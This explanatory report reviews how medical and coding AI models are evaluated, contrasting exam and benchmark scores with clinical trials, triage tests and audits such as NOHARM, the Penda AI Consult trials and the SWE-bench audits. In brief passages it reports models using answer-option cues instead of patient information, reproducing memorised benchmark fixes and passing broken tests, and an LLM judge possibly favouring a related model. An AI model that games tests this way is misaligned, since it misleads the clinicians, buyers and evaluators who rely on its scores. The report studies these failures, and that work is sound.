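Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the features that make benchmarks practical also hide what makes triage safe. A benchmark usually supplies a complete history and often a fixed set of answers, while a real patient may be frightened and leave out the most important symptom. Many benchmarks also weight all mistakes equally, so sending a healthy person to an emergency department counts as much as leaving someone with a heart attack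 at home.

Patient outcomes are the most direct evidence of clinical safety and benefit, but they are the hardest to obtain. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to the model and outcomes that matter more clinically, such as deaths, which have many other causes. Outcome trials also take so long that the model tested is usually out of date by publication. A hospital may therefore learn more about some risks from a good test of the model it plans to use than from a trial of an older model in another country.

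### Exam questions with missing or altered inputs

Current models answer nearly all medical exam questions correctly. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports a comparison in *Nature Medicine* in which Gemini scored 97.4% on questions from the US licensing exam. A high score is better evidence of medical skill if the model based its answers on the patient's information rather than on clues in how the questions were written.

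Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested this by removing or changing parts of the questions. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA, that pair a short case description with one or more images, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash. Clinicians identified 175 NEJM questions that should be impossible to answer without the image. *Nature Medicine* published a robustness study with the same lead authors and the same kinds of test in June 2026, but the figures below are from the 2025 preprint. The table gives GPT-5's results.

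| Change to the questions | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA: images removed | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM: images removed | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| 175 image-dependent questions: images removed | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Same 175, no images: options reordered | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Same 175, no images: wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Same 175, with images: options reordered | 66.3% | 70.9% |
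| Same 175, with images: wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| 40 questions: image swapped so that a different option is correct | 83.3% | 51.7% |

GPT-5 did almost as well on the JAMA questions without the images, so a high JAMA score is poor evidence that a model can read a scan. On the 175 questions that needed an image, GPT-5 scored 37.7% without one, compared with 20% for guessing. Its score fell to 20% when the researchers replaced the wrong options, which suggests that it had been using the options as a clue. It may have memorised some of the questions, since many are publicly available, or learned which diagnoses tend to appear together.

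Some of the other results are weaker. After the options were reordered, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly without the image but eight more with it, and Gu and colleagues suspect that the gain was partly chance. Swapping the images greatly reduced accuracy, but this test covered only 40 questions, and the new images may have been harder to interpret.

GPT-4o usually refused to answer the 175 questions without images, so it scored 3.4%, the lowest accuracy among the OpenAI and Google models tested. If a patient's scan had failed to upload, refusing would be much safer than guessing.

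Gu and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, and the developers have since released stronger models. Among those tested, the newer models held up somewhat better, so current models may rely less on clues than GPT-5 did. The age of the models matters less for the finding about the questions. If a 2025 model could answer 83% of the JAMA questions without seeing the images, a newer model's high score on the same questions does not show that it can read images.

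Rubric-scored conversations test models without giving them a list of answers to choose from. OpenAI's HealthBench uses this format, as did part of the comparison that EMARKETER describes. In open-ended medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%. Two products made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, scored 62.6% and 61.3%. They also scored below the general models on the exam, at 89.6% and 88.4%. These results would lead a hospital to choose a general model, but a test built around harm gave the opposite ranking.

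### NOHARM

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 consultations at Stanford in which a primary care physician asked a specialist for advice in writing. They changed details to protect patients' privacy. They listed 4,249 things a physician might do in these cases, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, and had three physicians rate each one from 1 to 9.

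A rating of 9 means that failing to recommend the action could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 means that recommending it could. Wu and colleagues counted harm as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was. The model writes its advice as free text, and an LLM judge compares the advice with the ratings. In the 2026 revision of the study, the judge agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (kappas of 0.80 and 0.78, respectively).

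One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy drug and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next dose more slowly, with other drugs to reduce the risk of a reaction. This second answer was more dangerous, but it also acknowledged her wishes and warned that she could have a worse reaction, so a reader without specialist knowledge could easily have preferred it.

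The two editions of the study cover different systems. The lowest 2025 figure is calculated from the published number of cases per severe harm.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | 31 models | 20 models and 4 clinical tools |
| Cases with potential for severe harm | 8.7% to 22.2% | 2.9% to 24.6% |
| Same measure if nobody intervened | about 29% | 37% |
| Omissions as a share of severe errors | 76.6% | over 80% |

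These figures describe potential harm, because nobody treated a patient on the models' advice. The editions are not directly comparable, since even the figure for doing nothing changed between them. Within each edition, though, every system did better than doing nothing. This counts in the models' favour where patients cannot reach a specialist, as Wu and colleagues argue. It matters less where the alternative is a competent physician.

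Wu and colleagues also compared the 2025 models with ten internal medicine physicians on 30 of the cases. The physicians could use the internet and medical references but not AI. On a safety score that gives more weight to more severe errors, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. A hospital's choice of model could therefore make care safer or more dangerous.

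Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. The scoring probably exaggerates how common omissions are, because the judge often counted an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician may arrange without being told. Omissions are most dangerous if the physician treats the model's answer as a complete plan.

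Existing benchmarks were only a moderate guide to safety. In the 2025 edition, the safety score correlated at 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and at 0.64 with LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Each therefore accounted for about 40% of the variance in safety. MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, had no statistically significant correlation with safety. This may be partly because strong models all score high on MedQA, which restricts the range of scores.

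The 2026 edition found that clinical tools, which search medical sources before they answer, did better than the leading general models, but the general models were ahead in EMARKETER's figures. The two studies tested different sets of products, and performance also depended on the prompt. General models did best on NOHARM when the prompt asked them to be thorough, while many of the clinical tools did better without that prompt.

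Other expert ratings show a similar range of potential harm. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which physicians rated 5% to 13% of answers to 222 patient questions as unsafe, depending on the model. Those models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old. The questions came from patients, whereas the NOHARM cases were difficult enough for a physician to ask a specialist, so comparing the two studies' percentages does not show which models were safer.

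### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York soon tested whether it could recognise how urgently people needed care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes 60 clinician-written cases across 21 areas of medicine. The researchers collected 960 responses by presenting each case under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race and gender and whether the text played down the symptoms.

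DHInsights reports that three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each case, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. But it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of all the emergencies. These misjudged cases included the early stages of respiratory failure and diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

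Sometimes the model identified dangerous findings in its explanation but still recommended an outpatient appointment within 24 to 48 hours. A test of medical knowledge could give the explanation full credit, even though a patient who followed the recommendation would get care too late.

ChatGPT Health also made many mistakes on non-urgent cases. The abstract gives 48% for emergencies and 35% for non-urgent cases, and epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) describes these as error rates. They are more likely to be the shares of correct answers. The only possible mistake with an emergency is to underestimate its urgency, and ChatGPT Health did so in 52% of emergencies, which leaves 48% correct. If so, it recommended more care than necessary in about two thirds of non-urgent cases, which could mean a great many unnecessary appointments for a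 product with millions of users.

Playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of a less urgent recommendation by 11.7. If ChatGPT Health would otherwise have given such a recommendation in 10% of cases, it would do so in about 57% when symptoms were played down. People often play down their own symptoms, so a test that uses only neutral descriptions may miss this effect. The patient's race, gender and access to care had no statistically significant effect, although a test of this size could miss small differences.

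Messages directing users to crisis support appeared inconsistently in cases involving suicidal thoughts. The inconsistency would be a serious fault even if the messages appeared in most cases, because a developer may rely on them to protect the users at greatest risk.

In the *Peer Review File*, which the journal published with the study, one reviewer calls the design and analysis rigorous but suggests that the missed emergencies probably reflect the distribution of the model's training data. That may well explain the errors, but it would not make them less dangerous to a patient.

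It is harder to say how often the errors would affect real users. Clinicians wrote the cases and included many more difficult emergencies than users would ask about on a typical day. The 960 responses also came from only 60 cases, so a few hard cases could strongly affect the results. Real users may give more detail or ask a follow-up question that changes the answer. They may also misunderstand or ignore the answer. Finding out what they do requires a trial with people.

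### The Oxford trial

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford. Each of the 1,298 participants, all from the general public, read medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

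The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and participants in the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
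| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either task. The models' knowledge of the conditions was excellent, but it gave users no advantage over a search engine.

The models were much worse at judging urgency than at naming conditions, even without a human user. Misjudged urgency was also the main danger in ChatGPT Health's errors and in the replies GPT-4 drafted to cancer patients. A benchmark that tests only diagnosis would have missed this weakness.

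The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* reports that participants often did not know which details the model needed, and that small differences in wording could change its advice. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

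Participants also struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of its conversations, but its users included one in their final answers only about half as often. The model would have to ask for missing details and make its most important advice hard to overlook, since better medical knowledge would not fix this problem.

The researchers then tried a cheaper test, with language models as the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, far more often than people did, and their results did not predict well how people would perform. The simulated users may have done better because a language model describes the symptoms fully and reads the whole reply. They can still help a developer find faults, but in this trial they would have made the chatbots look much more useful than they were.

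Rebecca Payne, the study's lead doctor, concluded that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". That conclusion goes beyond the trial's evidence. The participants were healthy people acting out a scenario, and someone who is ill may describe the symptoms better or consider the answer more carefully. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. The trial also compared people using a chatbot with people using other sources, not with people who had seen a physician. It is strong evidence that the models' scores when tested alone did not predict how well people would do when using them, but weaker evidence of how well people would do with a current model.

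Wu and colleagues tested a newer model with more expert users. In April 2026, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. For two cases they could use ordinary references without AI, for two they could also use GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour one condition.

Access to GPT-5.4 significantly improved the physicians' plans, but many physicians made little use of it. Those who messaged it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out appropriate recommendations it had made. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own or the model's alone.

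This result is encouraging, but it concerns written plans. The NOHARM scoring rewards completeness, so a physician may have gained points by copying a reminder about follow-up that she would have arranged anyway. The result does not show whether the improved plans would make patients healthier. Researchers in Kenya have come closest to answering that question.

### Clinicians' errors and patient outcomes in Kenya

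Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, a non-physician with three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda developed AI Consult, a tool that has used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinical officer's notes and suggest corrections. The clinical officer makes every decision.

Penda's quality team first reviewed 100 cases from an early version of the tool and found no unsafe advice. But in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel of physicians examined 1,469 records from the tool's use between July and September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), although 99% of the guidance agreed with local guidelines.

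If 7.8% of the recommendations in Penda's own sample had been harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would have been about one in 3,000. Either the tool had changed or, more probably, the two sets of reviewers had different standards for harm. A figure for expert-rated harm therefore means little unless the reader knows how the experts defined harm.

Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, the tool also removed all the risk in the clinician's initial notes. Comparing these counts is not enough to establish the net effect on safety, because a wrong dose of a dangerous drug is worse than an unnecessary cream. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* reports that a follow-up review found no patient harmed by the advice.

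Penda then redesigned the tool to run in the background and show a green, yellow or red signal. Clinical officers had to read a red warning before continuing, but they could still reject its advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied this version in nearly 40,000 visits. Penda had randomly given about half the clinical officers in each clinic access to it.

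A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinical officers had used the tool. Clinical officers with access to it made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment, 32% fewer in taking patients' histories and 10% fewer in ordering tests. Access to the tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 patients seen and one treatment error for about every 14. Every clinical officer with access who answered a survey said the tool improved their care.

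These are large benefits if the ratings are right. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis, so independent confirmation was important. The raters saw only the written records. A clinical officer who copied a sensible plan from the tool into the record would get a better rating, even if she would have given the same treatment without the tool and not written it down.

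Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The gap may have arisen because GPT-4.1 favoured advice from a related model, GPT-4o, as some LLM judges do. If Penda had relied on GPT-4.1's ratings alone, it would probably have overestimated the benefit.

Patients' own reports were less conclusive. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinical officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients in each group answered. Most primary care patients recover within days even after a mistake, so a sizeable reduction in errors may produce only a small difference in how many feel unwell.

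A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured outcomes more strictly. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinical officer had used the tool.

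| | With AI Consult | Without | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | Adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospitalisation | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | Adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Median patient satisfaction (out of 5) | 4 | 4 | No significant difference |

The raw percentages for treatment failure slightly favour the control group, but the adjusted odds ratio favours AI Consult. This can happen because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585.

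Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, so their odds ratio is a better guide than the raw percentages. Suppose one clinic treats sicker patients, and treatment fails for 4% of the 1,000 patients in its AI group and 5% of the 200 in its control group. At another clinic, treatment fails for 1% of 200 AI patients and 1.2% of 1,000 control patients. The AI group does better at both clinics, but its combined failure rate is 3.5%, compared with 1.8% for the control group. The confidence interval for the trial's odds ratio includes no benefit, and the trial did not establish that AI Consult improved patients' health.

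The trial did find better clinical work. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The tool could insert suggestions into the notes, so some of this improvement may again reflect better records. Antibiotic costs also fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run, though the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system.

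Physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in about a fifth of cases and partly in more than half, and the physicians judged the officers' response unjustified in 72% of cases. Poor uptake may therefore have limited the benefit. In the earlier study, Penda coached clinical officers to act on warnings and showed them how they compared with colleagues, and the tool's effect grew. The trial added no such incentives, so its results are closer to what a clinic could expect from installing the tool alone.

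No serious adverse event appeared to be due to AI Consult. This is reassuring about common harms, but Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to rule out rare ones. It was also too small to detect a modest benefit. They had planned the trial on the expectation that the tool would halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

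A trial with the same assumptions about dropout and differences between clinical officers would need about 36,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction from 2% to 1.5%. Agweyu and colleagues cite estimates of more than 100,000 patients for detecting modest differences in rarer events such as deaths and hospitalisations. Few hospitals could run such a trial before buying a tool, and the model would probably be obsolete by the time the trial ended.

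Fourteen days may also be too short to see some of the benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a Penda clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her detect an infant's heart defect. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent the child home, where a defect like this can go unnoticed for much longer than two weeks.

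## How a convenient measure becomes the standard

Even a trial with thousands of patients in Kenya could not establish whether AI Consult improved their health. A language model can sit a medical licensing exam in minutes, and a program can mark it for almost nothing. Naturally, exam scores are far more common than trials. But people can also come to treat a cheap measure as proof of readiness when nobody has checked it against outcomes. This tends to happen in steps:

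1. Researchers choose a measure because it is cheap and the data already exist.
2. Other researchers adopt it so that they can compare results.
3. Reviewers and buyers come to expect it.
4. Developers report it when they launch a model.
5. Regulators and buyers write it into rules and contracts.

Each person who adopts the measure has a sensible reason. A researcher who wants to compare a new model with an old one has to use the old one's test, and a hospital choosing among six vendors needs a common figure. But each may assume from the measure's popularity that somebody else has validated it.

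MedQA, for example, is a 2020 set of questions collected from medical licensing exams, which came with an answer key. Google reported a score of 67.6% in 2022 and 86.5% in 2023, so anyone could see its models were improving. But in 2025, the NOHARM study found no statistically significant link between MedQA scores and the safety of models' advice.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Researchers' papers and developers' launch announcements are public, so their habits are easy to study. Hospitals and vendors seldom publish their contracts, so it is hard to tell how often they include benchmark scores.

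### Cheap data and borrowed tests

Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmark papers contains the most detailed evidence on how researchers build their tests. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts reviewed those by hand and kept 445.

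Bean and colleagues report that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied exclusively on *convenience sampling*, which means using whatever data are at hand, and another 27.0% used it in part, although their recommendations mention only the 27.0%. Their example is AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on AIME does not predict how it will handle larger numbers.

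Scoring was similarly easy. In 81.3% of the benchmarks, a program checked at least some answers for an exact match with the key. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as is the case for "harmlessness". A benchmark that counts every refusal as harmless would reward a model for declining to tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and few used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

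These percentages are approximate because the two experts who coded the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.524). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and developers often report those when they launch a model.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- Define the phenomenon precisely, and measure its components separately.
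- Control for unrelated skills, such as following a strict answer format.
- Choose tasks that represent the whole range of the phenomenon.
- When reusing a dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results with the original.
- Check whether models have already seen the questions, and keep some questions private.
- Report uncertainty, and use statistical tests to compare models.
- Analyse the errors that models make.
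- Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the phenomenon.

A benchmark that followed these eight recommendations would be much more informative than most. But the recommendations are mainly about construct validity, and a hospital also needs criterion validity. A medical exam could meet all eight without anyone having checked whether models that score higher harm fewer patients.

Reuse makes a test more authoritative without making it more valid. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster, 2021) found that machine learning researchers working on the same task increasingly concentrated on a few datasets, and often borrowed datasets created for a different task. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses studied. Language research was a partial exception, and the study predates ChatGPT, so it is better evidence of how research communities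 behave than of which tests they use now.

Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers were also treating some popular datasets as tests of much broader abilities than the data covered. Researchers took ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, as a test of visual ability in general, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, as a test of general language understanding. Nobody had designed either dataset to cover such a broad ability systematically, and Raji and colleagues thought that no fixed dataset could do so.

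Orr and Kang traced the history of this practice in *AI as a Sport* (2024). In the 1960s, researchers began to share one engineer's collection of handwritten characters. In the 1980s, US government agencies made shared tests the official way to judge progress, and the Netflix Prize, a contest for predicting film ratings, later popularized competition on a single score. Orr and Kang argue that benchmarks owe their authority partly to collaboration, government funding and competition. This history does not show that any particular benchmark is invalid.

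### What health researchers measure

Health researchers also chose data that was easy to obtain. *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, a preprint by Bedi, Liu and colleagues later published in JAMA, examined 519 studies of language models from January 2022 to February 2024. Only 5% of the studies used data from real patient care. They most often tested medical knowledge (44.5%), for example with licensing exam questions.

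| What the studies measured | Share of 519 studies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.4% |
| Fairness, bias and toxicity | 15.8% |
| Robustness, for example to typing errors | 14.8% |
| Deployment considerations, such as cost and speed | 4.6% |
| Whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy | 1.2% |

Only 0.8% of the studies, about four, concerned clinical note-taking, although Bedi and colleagues say several US health systems were already using language models for it. Researchers studied exams far more than the note-taking tools that hospitals were buying, probably because exam questions are free and recordings of consultations are private and expensive to check.

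More recent figures show a higher but still low share of studies using real patient data. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 studies published up to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. Another 1,704 used exam-style tasks, and at least a quarter of all the studies had a sample smaller than 30. The rise from 5% to 23% is only a rough sign of progress, because it may partly reflect different definitions and because language models helped to sort the studies.

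Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, looked for measures of safety and trustworthiness in 247 studies. They searched the literature in January 2025, so their results exclude later studies. Accuracy was again the most common measure (57.9%). Two studies measured privacy protection, and none measured security.

The totals for fairness and explainability in this review are probably too high, because Matsuoka and colleagues assigned studies to categories by keywords. They placed 37.7% of the studies under "fairness and inclusiveness", but the keywords for that category included "concise" and "comprehensive". Similarly, "readability" counted towards explainability. A study that rated how concise and readable a chatbot's answers were could therefore appear in both totals.

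Studies also commonly assess usability and related impressions. *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders* describes 81 studies, most of them on mental health. Half focused on accuracy, and 42% were descriptive, covering aspects such as usability, trust or whether the output seemed plausible.

### Reviewers' expectations and launch announcements

The evidence that reviewers demand particular benchmarks is only indirect. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language processing, warns reviewers in its guidelines not to reject a paper merely because its results do not beat the best published score. The warning suggests that some reviewers do this, but doesn't show how often.

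The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cited results on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to show their models' progress. Similarly, developers often report accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, as their measure of bias. If a developer left the usual figure out of a launch announcement, readers might suspect that its model had done badly, so even a developer that doubts a benchmark has a reason to report it.

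### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified went through nearly the whole process in 18 months. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and it has to write a *patch*, a change to the code. A program then runs tests to check that the patch fixes the problem and breaks nothing else. Creating these realistic tasks took little work because the projects' own programmers had already written the tests.

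Some of the tests rejected correct patches, so OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, three to each problem. In August 2024 it released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), this set "became a standard metric reported in frontier model releases". OpenAI also tracked progress in autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks from its models.

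The engineers had checked this benchmark more carefully than most are checked. They looked at whether the problems were clear and the tests fair, but not at whether a model that passes the tests is useful to a software company.

Progress had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark explained the slowdown, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct patch did not need. One test failed any patch that did not contain a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

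The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, and amounts to about 82 of the 500. If those 82 were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The leading models were then within about three points of that limit, which left little room to tell them apart.

There is convincing evidence that some models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems for up to 15 turns each, and all three reproduced details of the original fixes or descriptions, including some exact lines of code. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI did not estimate how many points this exposure added to the models' scores.

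OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Before recommending Pro, OpenAI had tested whether models remembered its problems and found fewer and milder cases than with the old benchmark. It audited the quality of Pro's tasks only later, and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
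|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 in the public set |
| Rise in the best score | 74.9% to 80.9% in 6 months | 23.3% to 80.3% in 8 months |
| Tasks selected for close review | 138 | 286 |
| Broken tasks, as a share of the whole set | at least 16% | about 30% |

AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks in Pro to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation about five months after making it.

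The Pro scores are oddly high if so many tasks were broken. The best model scored 80.3%, passing about 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps more than 100. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete patch could pass, but by either count there were too few of these to explain all the extra passes. In the other cases, the model presumably guessed the hidden requirements or had seen them before.

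OpenAI deserves credit for publishing two audits that cast doubt on its own earlier advice, though it has an interest in the results because its models compete on these tests. The Verified audit examined only problems that a model had often failed, so it was bound to find mainly flaws that make models look worse than they are. These flaws matter for safety because a company that relies on the score could underestimate a dangerous capability. For a software company buying a coding tool, tests that bad patches can pass are a bigger problem.

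Other evaluators still run the benchmark with a warning. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels it "Flawed". Epoch uses 484 of the 500 problems, and in February 2026 it substantially upgraded the software through which models work on them. Epoch and a developer can therefore report different scores for the same model, which weakens the main reason for having a common test.

### Whether programmers would accept the code

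METR tested SWE-bench Verified against something closer to real use. Open-source projects have maintainers, who decide whether to merge a proposed change into the main code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.)

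The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years before. They would have merged only 68% of them, so a rejection does not always mean a patch is bad. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 34.9 points without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or did not fix the problem.

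The size of the gap is uncertain because the adjustment rests on so few human patches. The true figure for human patches could plausibly be between about 54% and 80%, which would put the gap at roughly 17 to 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which seems doubtful given OpenAI's audit. But when METR had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 problems, it found a valid patch for only one of the problems.

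METR cautions that the models had one attempt each, whereas programmers normally revise their work after a maintainer comments on it, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems with style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. The merge rate seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but this difference largely disappeared when METR counted only the models that had led the field at their release. The study is strong evidence that a score of 60% did not mean that a model could resolve 60% of a project's problems unaided, but it is weak evidence about how large the gap is today.

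A software company wants code that works and that others can maintain for years, and a maintainer's decision is itself a proxy for that. It is a much closer proxy than the tests, and METR collected these decisions by paying four people to read a few hundred patches.

### What regulators and buyers accept

Regulators already use some convenient measures. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model faces extra duties if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can calculate this figure before testing the model. The Act also lists benchmarks among the criteria the European Commission may use to decide which other models face these duties.

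This is a sensible use of a proxy. The threshold is used to select models for closer scrutiny, and a developer can argue that its model should be exempt. A model below the threshold isn't certified as safe. The Commission's own scientists at the Joint Research Centre have also warned about benchmarks. Their review of about 100 critical studies, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), raises concerns that Ulurmak and Kurban list as construct validity, incentives and gaming.

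In the United States, developers of some medical software don't have to submit evidence to the regulator. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain software from regulation as a medical device if it gives recommendations to clinicians who can independently review the basis for them. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The exemption could cover a tool that drafts replies for clinicians to check, but not a chatbot that advises patients directly.

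The exemption uses the opportunity to review a recommendation as a proxy for effective review, but physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues often missed the errors in faulty drafts. Whether the exemption is safe for a given tool therefore depends on how well physicians catch the tool's errors, which the vendor does not have to measure.

The FDA asks for more when software does count as a device. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that manufacturers test AI devices on data they did not use in development and report performance for relevant groups of patients. This would rule out a licensing exam as the main evidence for most clinical uses. It would still allow many devices onto the market without a trial of patient outcomes, as the FDA has long done for moderate-risk devices.

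Utah has gone further in letting software act alone. In January 2026 it began a pilot in which a system from Doctronic renews certain prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Politico reported that Doctronic had given the state data from 500 urgent-care cases, in which the system's treatment plans matched physicians' 99.2% of the time. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication before the system could work unsupervised.

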